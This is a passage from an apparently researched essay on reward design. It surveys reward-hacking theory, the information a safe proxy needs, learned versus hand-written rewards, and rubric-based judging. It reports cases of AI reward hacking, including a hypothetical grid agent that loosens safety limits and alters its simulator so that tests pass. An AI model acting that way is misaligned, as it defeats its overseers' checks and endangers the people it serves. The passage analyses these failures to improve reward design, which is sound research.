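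Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes every random policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Unhackable means that no change of policy raises the value under one reward while lowering it under the other. A policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates say how often it takes each action in each situation, and its value is a weighted sum of those coordinates. Each reward therefore has a direction in which value rises fastest. Unless the two directions match, some small step raises the value under one reward and lowers it under the other, and random policies leave room to take that step. The result still holds for the set of policies that score close to the maximum and for the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both leave room for such a step.

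The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment. As long as at least two of the policies behave differently, for every reward there is another that is unhackable with it and ranks the policies differently, without ranking them all equally. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually changing the original reward towards one that reverses part of its ranking. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, and the reward at that point is unhackable with the original.

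"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy a simplification of the true reward if it turns differences between policies into ties but never reverses their order or breaks a tie. Some rewards have no useful simplification. In one small environment with four policies, no reward can make the two middle-ranked policies tie without making all four tie.

This explains what happens when a designer drops the last of her sorting criteria. The chat assistant's answers earned 55 points for safety and 11 per fact, and lost 0.01 per word, with a limit of 1,000 words. Dropping length simplifies the comparison of single answers, because the length penalty is at most 10 points, less than one fact is worth. But if a policy adds 900 words to every answer and a fact to half of them, its average score rises by 5.5 points without the length term and falls by 3.5 with it. A strict lexicographic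 rule applied to the averages would accept the extra words, but a designer who chose these weights because she cares about length at that rate would not.

The definition is probably too strict for everyday use, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if the only reversal involves a policy that training would never find. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score badly on clean dishes and very well on what people want, but developers don't need to worry about that case. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls the definition particularly strict, and gives a guarantee for only two policies, a reference policy and the best one under the learned reward.

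Still, the theorem supports the claim that an incomplete reward misranks some cases, and it applies wherever the reward came from. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable too. They recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before release. A designer who replaces her list with a neural network may get fewer errors, or errors that are harder to find, but she is very unlikely to eliminate them.

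### How much a designer would have to say

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much information a safe reward has to contain. In their model, a designer fixes a proxy reward in advance. An agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning it scores only the outcome, not the actions that led to it.

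They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold, set somewhere between the outcomes produced by two robots. One is controlled by an untrained network, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is highly capable but maximises an arbitrary reward, so it might rearrange the world in ways that suit nobody. The danger in this model therefore comes from the robot's competence.

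To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))]

V is the safety threshold, and ε is close to zero if optimising an arbitrary reward nearly always yields almost nothing of value. p is the probability that a capable agent can bring about the outcome most likely to be achievable. The designer writes the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes will be achievable. If each outcome has a one in a million chance of being achievable, she has to give high scores to about a million safe outcomes before she can expect one of them to be achievable.

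The answer depends heavily on the numbers. With V = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes gives at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible. With ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, she would need at least about 500 million. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind, since they consider an agent that maintains a company's software, where just describing one outcome might take terabytes.

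The main result also assumes that learning how good one outcome is gives the agent no information about any other. But a real criterion as short as "no blackouts" applies to countless outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of equally good outcomes, and argue that grouping hardly helps. Their argument assumes that an agent can achieve either every outcome in a group or none of them. If some large group of good outcomes is almost always within reach, p is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits. The mathematics doesn't establish whether such groups exist, which depends on whether a few features that people can name determine how good an outcome is.

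Suppose an agent runs the software for an electricity grid, and its reward falls with each power cut and rises with each simulation test passed. Most power cuts happen because safety sensors shut equipment down. The agent therefore loosens the safety limits, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could rule out both tricks after seeing them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to rule out beforehand.

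They also prove that for any limit on the information in the proxy, weak enough optimisation of some proxy within that limit does better than an uninformed policy. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. They leave open what happens when the designer keeps updating the proxy, or when developers stop training early and release a system that no longer learns. Inverse reward design also falls outside the main scenario, because it doesn't maximise the written reward literally.

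### Rewarding one correct step

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, tested a criterion that is correct but covers only part of a task. They gave a seven-billion-parameter language model a list of 5 to 16 activities and asked for the largest set that didn't overlap. The standard method is to sort the activities by end time, then go through them in order and keep each one that starts after the last kept activity has ended. The table applies this method to one of their examples.

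| Activity, sorted by end time | Time | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 04:48 to 06:14 | Yes |
| 1 | 06:09 to 07:24 | No, it overlaps with 5 |
| 2 | 07:13 to 08:23 | Yes |
| 3 | 07:29 to 09:28 | No, it overlaps with 2 |
| 4 | 08:24 to 10:18 | Yes |

Sorting is the first step of a method that always works, so it seems a sensible thing to reward.

When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only correct sorting, accuracy on the actual question fell to nearly zero. The model gave the full sorted list as its answer, including activities that overlapped. It could have earned the same reward by sorting the activities in its working and then giving the right schedule, but the reward gave it no incentive to keep doing the rest of the task. This failure differs from the city's, where roads and pipes competed for money.

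Sorting was also a poor guide to whether the model could solve the problem. After training on exact schedules instead, the model's most common answer was right for about 72% of test problems, but only about 2% of its responses contained a correctly sorted list. A reward for sorting would have given most of that model's correct responses a score of zero. Training on an equal mix of rewards for the final number, the schedule and the sorting brought accuracy back to roughly the level of training on schedules, but didn't improve sorting on the test problems. There is no sign that including the sorting reward helped or did harm.

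*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows in theory how even a small reward for a useful step can keep an agent from going further, as the reward for avoiding thirst did in Hungry Thirsty. If a goal earns 100 points but takes about 50 steps to reach again, the agent averages about 2 points per step, so 5 points per step for being at a halfway stage is enough to keep it there. In the scheduling experiment, the sorting reward was the only one, so it had no other reward to outweigh.

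Alam and Rastogi also tried rewarding sorting first and correct answers later. After 10 rounds of training on sorting, the model recovered. After 20 or 30 rounds it struggled to recover, and after 30 its answers did not improve even on the training problems. This is probably because the model learned by comparing eight attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, all eight are wrong 92% of the time, and when all eight score zero the model has nothing to learn from. The collapse was observed in one fairly small model on one task, and a model that still got some answers right might recover easily. But it suggests a limit to fixing a list as one goes along, because a designer who adds the missing criterion late may find that the system no longer does anything the new criterion can reward.

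## When hand-written structure generalises better than a learned model

With limited data, a learned reward model may rank new cases worse than a short hand-written list does, because a model that can express more also has more to learn. This matters for a designer who has seen a short list fail in the ways described above and might prefer to learn the whole reward from data. Her reason would be the fourth step in the argument for a trade-off, that a learned model captures more than a list does through terms that nobody defined.

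A reward can be wrong because it cannot express something that people care about, which statisticians call bias. It can also be wrong because of estimation error, which means there was too little data to settle its weights, so a different sample would have produced a different reward. A flexible model usually has little bias, while a hand-written rule with fixed weights has no estimation error.

To compare hand-written structure with a learned model, suppose that the true value of an outcome is x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃. The system measures 50 features, 47 of which are irrelevant. The features are independent, and each has a mean of zero and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. When people score an outcome, they report its true value plus random noise, which also has a variance of 1.

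A designer who overlooks x₃ writes the reward x₁ + x₂. It is off by 0.5x₃, and the square of that averages 0.25, however many scores people provide. A system that starts with no idea which features matter can fit all 50 weights by least squares, which finds the weights whose predictions have the smallest total squared distance from the reported scores. If the features and the noise follow bell curves, then after n scored outcomes its expected squared error on the true value of a new outcome is

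50 / (n − 50 − 1)

Replacing both 50s in the formula with 3 gives the error for a designer who chooses the right three features and fits only their weights.

| Scored outcomes | x₁ + x₂, written by hand | 50 fitted weights | Fitted weights on the right 3 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.02 | 0.03 |
| 251 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The hand-written rule is better with fewer than 251 scores, and the 50-weight model is better with more. The method in the last column does better than both, because nearly all of the 50-weight model's error comes from the 47 features that a well-informed person could have ruled out.

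These figures assume that new outcomes resemble the old ones. If the variance of x₃ rises to 9 when the system is in use, the hand-written rule's error rises to 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. With 500 scores, the fitted model's error rises only from 0.11 to about 0.13, because the model has learned the approximate weight of x₃. This is the kind of case people mean when they say that hand-written rewards generalise poorly.

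But suppose an irrelevant feature changes instead, and its variance rises to 400. The hand-written rule ignores that feature, so its error stays at 0.25. The fitted model has given it a small weight by chance, so the model's error rises to 1. Training a policy can cause either kind of change, because it pushes outcomes away from the ones people scored.

Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) use the term "bias bias" for the habit of removing bias from a model without accounting for the estimation error this adds. One example is a shop's rule that a customer has left for good if she has bought nothing for nine months. The rule probably has a high bias, but it has only one number to estimate. They recommend testing several quite different models against each other, because nobody can tell from one model alone whether it balances bias and estimation error well.

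### Simple rules against regression

Psychologists compared hand-set weights with fitted ones decades before anyone trained a reward model. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Robyn Dawes, 1979) describes several ways of predicting how highly teachers at the University of Oregon would rate 111 psychology graduate students. Dawes had each student's test score, undergraduate grades, and a measure of how selective their previous college was.

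When Dawes tested regression weights on students he hadn't used to fit them, the predictions correlated 0.38 with the ratings. Putting the three measurements on the same scale and adding them with equal weights gave 0.48. The admissions committee's own ratings gave 0.19, though only 23 of the students had comparable ones. With a sample this small, the gap between 0.38 and 0.48 could be partly luck. But Dawes cites simulations showing that regression may need 15 to 20 cases per measurement before it beats equal weights.

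In the worked example, the fitted model needed only about five cases per feature to overtake the hand-written rule, partly because the scores were fairly reliable. If the noise had a variance of 4 instead of 1, the fitted model's error would be four times as large, and it would need 851 cases, or 17 per feature.

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing what to measure and knowing which direction is better, but bad at combining the measurements. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had recorded did. Even a very crude combination can be enough. One of Dawes's formulas, a couple's rate of lovemaking minus their rate of fighting, correlated 0.40 with how happy 27 people said they were, although neither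 rate was a significant predictor alone.

So equal weights still contain a lot of hand-written knowledge. Someone picked three measurements out of everything known about a student and knew that higher was better on each. Dawes's argument requires higher to be better on each measurement whatever the values of the others. It would not apply to the mug that should travel 20 cm above the table, because higher is better there only up to a point.

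Dawes also recommended simple weights when there is no measured outcome to fit. A department might want students who will do well over a whole career, but it can't check until at least 20 years after they graduate. Reward designers often have the same problem, and in reward learning they fit people's judgements instead. Psychologists had tried this too, fitting a weighted sum to an expert's judgements and using it in place of the expert. The sum usually predicted real outcomes better than she did, probably because it applies her general policy without her inconsistencies. In a study of 29 clinical psychologists who made diagnoses from a personality test, the formula did better than the psychologist it imitated in 26 cases. This is good evidence for learning weights from people, provided that people have already chosen the features.

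Sorting criteria have also done well in such contests. Take-the-best, a sorting rule from psychology, uses yes-or-no cues and estimates their order from data instead of having a designer set it. It ranks cues by validity, the share of correct answers a cue gives among the pairs it separates.

*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) uses homelessness in American cities as an example. Los Angeles and New York have rent control, while Chicago and New Orleans do not, so rent control separates four pairs of these cities. Predicting more homelessness in the city with rent control is correct for three of the four pairs, which gives a validity of 0.75. This rule wrongly places New York, with 5,024 homeless people per million, above Chicago, with 6,618. In the full data, rent control has a validity of 0.90 and comes first, ahead of a low vacancy rate.

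Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best in 1999 on 20 prediction problems, including house prices, rainfall and school drop-out rates. Each problem had 11 to 395 cases and 3 to 19 cues. Regression fitted the training cases better, but take-the-best was more accurate on average on new cases, even though it looked up fewer than a third of the cues.

A more thorough search for the best order of cues can make predictions worse. Nine cues can be ordered in 362,880 ways. In a test on the populations of 83 German cities, researchers found the order that worked best on half of the cities, but on the other half it did worse than simply ordering the cues by validity. The searched order was overfitted, because it reflected accidents of the first half as well as real patterns.

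But regression was not a very strong baseline. A Bayesian network, which estimates how the cues depend on one another, took days to compute and beat take-the-best by up to three percentage points on average. In the homelessness test, the researchers had also reduced five of the six cues to above or below the median, which threw away detail that regression could have used. The results show that a sorted list can beat a learned model that is poorly suited to a small sample, but not that sorting beats learning in general.

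Gigerenzer and colleagues also work out when a sorted list should do well. If each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, as in the sum that reproduced the designer's order for chat answers, no weighted sum of yes-or-no cues can beat take-the-best. Four of the 20 problems had weights like this. When useful cues are plentiful, equal weights do better than take-the-best, because many minor cues can correct a misleading one.

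### Structure inside learned rewards

Robots that learn rewards are a closer test than predicting homelessness, because a reward changes what a policy does, whereas a prediction about homelessness doesn't change the cities. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that lets a person teach a robot arm one feature at a time. To teach it closeness to a laptop, she holds the arm directly above the laptop and then guides it away until she is comfortable with the distance. A neural network learns to produce a number that decreases along this path. A path with 31 recorded positions contains 465 ordered pairs, so a few paths provide a lot of information. The robot then uses demonstrations or corrections to learn how to weight the features.

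This method was compared with a deep network that learned a reward directly from demonstrations. In one set of tests, both methods started with two known features, and the true reward also depended on a third. When an expert taught the third feature, the resulting reward was closer to the true one than the deep network's, regardless of the amount of data. The deep network had more data points, but its results did not consistently improve with more demonstrations.

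Teaching every feature from scratch gave mixed results. When the reward depended only on height above the table, the deep network caught up once it had enough data. With two or three features, the expert's features did better than the network. Features taught by 12 novices, who dragged a simulated arm with a mouse, had no reliable advantage. A single novice-taught feature had been good enough when the robot already knew two others, but combining three noisy features did not work as well.

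Although that comparison favoured the deep network, which learned from an expert's demonstrations on a real arm, it still shows that structure helps only if it is reasonably accurate. The researchers also told people which features to teach, which made teaching easier than in practice, where people would have to notice that a feature was missing. Accidental correlations between positions and orientations made it surprisingly difficult to train on both together, so the researchers used only one or the other, which is another hand-specified prior. The resulting reward generalises better, but it is not fully interpretable, because a neural network computes each named feature.

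Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed more than 100 papers on how robots represent a task. They compared raw sensor readings, lists of features, embeddings (numbers that a network learns to produce) and graphs. They conclude that more structure leads to better performance but always requires more human effort. Someone who doesn't list features has to collect more demonstrations, and more varied ones.

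The proposed score for how well a robot's features match a person's measures how closely weighted sums of the robot's features can reproduce the person's, then subtracts a penalty λ for each feature the robot uses. In the worked example, the person's features are x₁, x₂ and x₃. A list of only x₁ and x₂ can't reproduce x₃ at all, which lowers the score by 1 on average, so the list scores −1 − 2λ. The full set of 50 features reproduces all three and scores −50λ. The two-feature list scores higher than the full set if λ is above 1/48, and the right three features, which score −3λ, beat both for any λ between 0 and 1. The designer chooses λ, but in the least-squares formula the penalty for a surplus feature depends on how much data she has.

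In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) asked a language model to rate answers from 1 to 10 on 13 named qualities, including factual accuracy, detail and readability, and added length as a fourteenth feature. They then fitted the 14 weights to people's choices with logistic regression, which here amounts to the Bradley-Terry rule with a weighted sum as the reward. For comparison, they trained Flan-T5, a language model with three billion parameters, as a standard reward model on the same choices. They also used Flan-T5 for the ratings in one version of their method, and GPT-3.5 in another.

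Two tests measured how the rewards behaved when a system searched for high scores. In the first, a separate reward model trained on more data stood in for the true judge. Go and colleagues trained each method on this judge's choices, then used the method to pick the answer it scored highest from larger and larger sets. The table shows how consistently the judge's score rose with the learned score, where 1 means it always did. In the second test, a different language model, Claude 2, compared the highest-scoring of 16 answers with a randomly chosen one.

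| Reward | Agreement with judge, chat data | Agreement with judge, Reddit data | Win rate, chat data | Win rate, Reddit data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 features rated by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81% | 67% |
| 14 features rated by Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74% | 58% |
| Standard reward model | 0.665 | 0.057 | 59% | 56% |

On the Reddit data, using the standard reward to choose from more answers had almost no consistent effect on the judge's score. The version with GPT-3.5 had an easier test, because it chose from at most 16 answers, while the others chose from up to 256. Its win rates also come from a single trial.

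Go and colleagues measured estimation error almost directly. They trained two reward models with named features and two standard ones, each on a separate sample, and checked whether the two of each kind agreed. The two with named features agreed closely once each had learned from more than about 500 choices, while the two standard models agreed less well even with 10,000.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the language model doing the rating rather than from the list of features. When Flan-T5 rated only how helpful each answer was, the win rate on the chat data was 71%, compared with 59% for the standard reward model. Six features gave 75% and all 14 gave 74%, differences within the margin of error. Flan-T5 had learned a lot about what makes an answer helpful before it was applied to this data, and a single rating was enough to use that knowledge. More training data also helped. The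 judge from the chat test, which had learned from a larger dataset, had a win rate of 83%, slightly higher than any version with named features. On the Reddit data, its counterpart reached 62%, lower than the version with GPT-3.5.

The fitted weights are easy to read, but some are strange. A higher rating was meant to be better on all 13 qualities, yet readability had a weight of +0.18 with GPT-3.5's ratings and −0.12 with Flan-T5's. The ratings overlap a lot, so the regression probably subtracted one to correct for another. The negative weight may do no harm on ordinary answers, but a policy could increase its reward by making its answers harder to read. Fixing the direction of each feature by hand, as Dawes would have done, rules this out. Length had a weight of +0.10 with GPT-3.5's ratings. A neural reward model can also learn to favour long answers, but in a list of 14 weights the designer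 can see the preference and delete it.

Designers can also keep the neural network and use named features only to guide it. *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022) tested this in an eight-by-eight grid. The agent was supposed to move from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the designers supplied eight yes-or-no symbols, one for each edge and corner. One auxiliary model estimated which symbolic states helped predict where a path ended, and another estimated which explained the teacher's preference between two paths. Training penalised the reward network for distributing reward differently from these estimates, which acted as a soft prior.

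The method recovered the structure of the true reward from 40 comparisons, while a standard method needed 96. The evidence is preliminary, because the teacher was a program that never made mistakes. The symbols may also have revealed more about the reward than usual, since one of them is true only at the goal.

A much simpler prior also worked well in the same study. The standard method had trouble partly because it learned positive rewards for every square, which gave the agent a reason never to finish. When Verma and Metcalf forced every reward to be zero or negative, the standard method found the best policy too, although its reward was still less similar to the true one than the reward from their own method.

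### How learned rewards fail on unfamiliar cases

Researchers often judge a learned reward by the agent that trained alongside it. That agent helped generate the examples that people compared, so their comparisons could correct the reward's mistakes during training. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) instead froze the finished reward and trained new agents on it from scratch.

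One environment has two rooms, and the agent should stay in one of them. The original agents mostly did, so the data contained few examples from the other room. The reward networks sometimes scored parts of that room higher than anything in the correct one, and some of the new agents ended up with almost no true reward. The same failure occurs in the worked example when an irrelevant feature moves far outside its usual range. Averaging five networks trained on resampled data meant that every new agent did at least as well as the original, because the networks' errors in the unfamiliar room differed and partly cancelled out.

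McKinney and colleagues also used HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged animal learns to run. When the original agent practised more between rounds of comparisons, it ran better, but new agents trained on the frozen reward ran worse. The researchers suspect that good running came to dominate the comparisons, so the reward gave beginners poor guidance. The true reward in HalfCheetah is close to a weighted sum of the measurements, so a short formula with the right terms would have guided a beginner and an expert equally well. These are simple environments, though, and extra practice had no clear effect in the grid tests. Hand-written rewards can also work with one learning algorithm and fail with another, as Booth and colleagues found in Hungry Thirsty.

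Reward models for chat assistants also generalise unevenly. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on more than 18,000 pairs of answers to real users' requests. Some were reward models trained on preferences, and others were general language models asked to compare answers. The requests covered 49 kinds of situation, 37 about helpfulness and 12 about avoiding harm.

The best models were fairly consistent on helpfulness but not on harm. In scenarios involving sex, some chose the better answer more than 70% of the time, while others did worse than chance. All of them were weak on privacy and intellectual property. Among the top ten models, those that ranked higher on helpfulness tended to rank lower on avoiding harm (correlation −0.57). A single accuracy figure would not show this, and a developer who chose a model for its helpfulness might get poor judgement on dangerous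 requests.

Accuracy also fell by an average of 17.5% when models had to identify the best of several answers instead of the better of two. Some of this drop is expected, because a model that judges each pair correctly 80% of the time would rank the best answer above two others only 64% of the time if its mistakes were independent. But developers use rewards to pick the best of many answers, and scores on this harder test generally predicted a reward model's usefulness better than scores on pairs did.

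The benchmark's correct answers came from GPT-4's ratings, which agreed with human annotators on roughly three-quarters of a sample, so some of the errors are disagreements about the labels. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and their scores don't describe current ones. Most importantly for comparing the two approaches, the benchmark didn't test any hand-written rewards. Zhou and colleagues did give language models more complex written criteria for helpfulness, but this tended to make the models less accurate.

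### When another feature is worth adding

The fourth step in the argument is therefore right about what a learned model can express, but what the model captures depends on the data and on whether value comes from a few large features or many small ones.

In the worked example, suppose the other 47 features each have a true weight of 0.1 instead of zero. The designer's list omits all of them as well as x₃, so its error rises by 47 × 0.01 to 0.72. The 50-weight model's error stays the same because it was already estimating those weights. It now becomes more accurate than the list after about 120 scored outcomes instead of 251. A household robot may face this situation if people care a little about many things.

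Adding a feature with true weight w, and fitting that weight to n scored outcomes, removes a squared error of about w² but adds an estimation error of about 1/n. As a rough rule, the feature is worth adding once n exceeds 1/w², which is about four outcomes for a weight of 0.5 and about 400 for a weight of 0.05. A designer who names a few features with large weights therefore gains a lot from very little data. She is unlikely to name hundreds of features with small weights, and a learned model can find those only if it has many varied examples.

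Hand-written structure works better than a learned model when feedback is scarce or noisy, a few features account for most of the value, and the designer knows whether more or less of each is better. A learned model works better when feedback is plentiful, many features each matter a little or combine in ways nobody can write down, and the cases it is used on resemble its training data.

Hard optimisation can overturn either advantage. With 500 scored outcomes, the 50-weight model typically gives an irrelevant feature a weight of about 0.05, positive or negative. If a policy can push that feature to 100 in the rewarded direction, it earns about 5 points for doing nothing useful. The hand-written rule would give it no points for this. But the rule ignores x₃, just as the city's proxy ignored pipes, so its score would rise with a small gain in x₁ however much x₃ was lost. The fitted model's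 score would almost certainly fall if the loss were large.

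## Criteria written in plain language and judged by a model

A designer can also write each criterion as a sentence and have a language model, the judge, decide whether an answer meets it. The program that searched an answer about paracetamol for "four hours" gave full marks to a list of fragments. If the criterion is instead "The answer tells the reader to wait at least four hours between doses", a competent judge rejects the fragments and accepts "leave a gap of four hours or more", along with many other wordings the designer never thought of. A list of such sentences, usually with weights, is called a rubric.

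A rubric therefore covers more cases than phrase-matching does, but its wording doesn't fully determine what is rewarded. The reward depends on how the judge responds when given the criterion and an answer together. If an answer says "take it four times a day, evenly spaced", one judge may infer a six-hour gap and say yes, while another says no because the answer never states the gap. The designer can't tell which judge she has by rereading her criterion.

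### From broad principles to narrow questions

The approach goes back to Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022. They wrote a short list of general principles, and a language model used these to generate training data, including comparisons between answers. A reward model learned from the comparisons. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to control which requests a chat assistant refuses and in what tone. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), they object that a principle like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm.

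Mu and colleagues started from the kind of instruction a company gives human annotators. For a request the assistant should refuse, a simplified version gives 7 points to a short apology with a statement that the assistant can't help, takes off a point for each fault, such as a judgemental remark, and gives 1 point to anything with disallowed content. Language models applied long instructions like this less accurately than they answered narrow questions. The researchers therefore split the instruction into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer: it contains an apology, it refuses, it is judgemental, it complies with at least part of the request. A judge model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Written rules then sort the combinations of propositions into classes, from ideal to disallowed.

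These probabilities are the features φ in a weighted sum, which is added to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = learned reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

There are about 20 features for each type of request. To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four answers to each request: for a request to refuse, one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one with the disallowed content. The written rules rank the four. For every pair in which answer a should beat answer b, the fitting procedure then tries to reduce

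max(0, 1 + total(b) − total(a)).

Suppose the learned model gives 2 points to working malware and 0.5 to a polite refusal. The loss is 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5, and it reaches zero once the weighted propositions favour the refusal by 2.5 points. A fitted weight therefore partly reflects how much the learned model's scores need correcting, so it isn't a direct measure of how much the designer values a refusal. A different learned model would need different weights.

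The table shows results from researchers on the team, who labelled answers without knowing which model had written them. The last column combines the other two and is low if either is low.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
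| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules did better than human feedback mainly by avoiding needless refusals, but the human data had known problems. The first model trained on it refused every safe request in the evaluation, because only a third of the comparisons for safe requests included a refusal as a bad example. The researchers had to fix the data by hand. Mu and colleagues count this in favour of rules, since a rule penalises a needless refusal whenever one occurs, whatever the mix of examples.

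The gain over helpfulness data alone is only 1.3 points, about the size of the uncertainty. The gain was much clearer on 790 unsafe requests from real conversations. The share of answers without disallowed content rose from 69% to 96% as measured by the propositions themselves, and from 86% to 95% as measured by a separate safety classifier.

Mu and colleagues also show how much the reward depends on the judge. They labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the questions. The largest judge answered 94% of the questions correctly on average, and the smallest 44%. Models trained with smaller judges refused more safe requests, although the propositions were the same. Safety refusals suit this method unusually well because the company had already decided in detail what it wanted. Mu and colleagues expect explicit rules to be harder to write for something like essay quality.

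### A new rubric for every question

One way to cover open-ended tasks is to write a separate rubric for each question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using a reference answer as a guide. Each criterion has a label, which the researchers turned into a weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

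One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies shortened versions of the seven criteria to two invented answers. The first gives the safe dose and explains why. The second repeats the patient's data, calculates 780 units and recommends giving all of it.

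| Criterion | Weight | Safe answer | Unsafe answer, strict judge | Unsafe answer, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula for the full dose | 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units in four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No | No |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 0.7 | Yes | No | No |
| Shows the calculation before noting the lower, safer dose | 0.7 | No | No | Yes |
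| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Says the result is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | No | No | Yes |
| Warns about correcting too quickly | 0.9 | Yes | No | No |
| **Reward** | | **0.49** | **0.32** | **0.51** |

The lenient judge gives the unsafe answer full credit for two criteria that it only half meets, because it shows the calculation and says that the result is severe. That credit is enough to rank it first. The weighted sum also contributes to this ranking. Under the instructions for writing rubrics, an answer that misses an essential criterion is invalid, but in a sum the important and optional criteria can make up for the miss. Sorting by the essential criteria first would at least have followed that instruction, though here each answer meets one of the two.

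Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with several different rewards, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge for all of them. In the simplest baseline, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without any criteria. The best rubric method had relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and of 7% on a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being correct and concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

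The HealthBench gain calls for some caution because GPT-4o-mini also graded the test. A model that had learned what this judge rewards would also have scored well. The gain was smaller on the science test, which avoids this problem because it has fixed answers.

The best method had the judge give a single rating from 1 to 10 based on the whole rubric, instead of computing a weighted sum, so the judge determined how the criteria were combined. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that explicit weights are easier to interpret but say they can be brittle. A designer who chooses this method can still read the criteria, but their exact meaning and the rule for combining them aren't written down.

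Nobody is likely to read all the criteria, because the medical set alone contains about 155,000. In one comparison on HealthBench, rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers (35.9%) worked about as well as rubrics written by people (34.8%), while rubrics written without reference answers reached 32.0%. The expert knowledge in the reference answers seems to matter more than whether a person or a model writes the rubric.

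*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies a similar method to 130,000 requests from real users. Small models first write answers of varying quality to each request. A larger model then lists the ways an answer could fail, as yes-or-no questions, and gives each question a weight from 0 to 100. Training with these checklists worked better than training with checklists written from the request alone, probably because actual answers contain faults that are hard to predict from the request.

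The judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 on every checklist question 25 times, and the method averages these scores. If a short program can check a question exactly, such as whether a word appears, the method averages the program's score of 0 or 100 with the judge's. The answer with the higher weighted average over the checklist is treated as the better of the two, and the model trains on the pairs whose scores differ most on at least one question. The table compares this method with two other ways of choosing the better answer. Skywork is a reward model trained on preferences. The first two tests measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two compare its answers to general requests with another model's.

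| Source of the preference | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Same judge, one overall score | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Same judge with checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The checklist was the only source of feedback that improved the model on all four of these tests and on a fifth, which measures instruction following. The last two rows use the same judge, so the difference between them is good evidence for the checklist itself. But the title overstates the result, because Skywork did better on both tests of general requests, and by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. Skywork also predicted people's preferences more accurately on a standard benchmark, especially for safety (93% against 71%). A checklist drawn from a request covers what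 the user asked for, but people also care about other things.

### When the judge gives credit it shouldn't

The lenient judge in the bicarbonate example misjudged one answer, and a model trained on its verdicts can learn to write more answers that it misjudges. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical questions and on science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one, keeping the rubrics and all other settings the same. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training.

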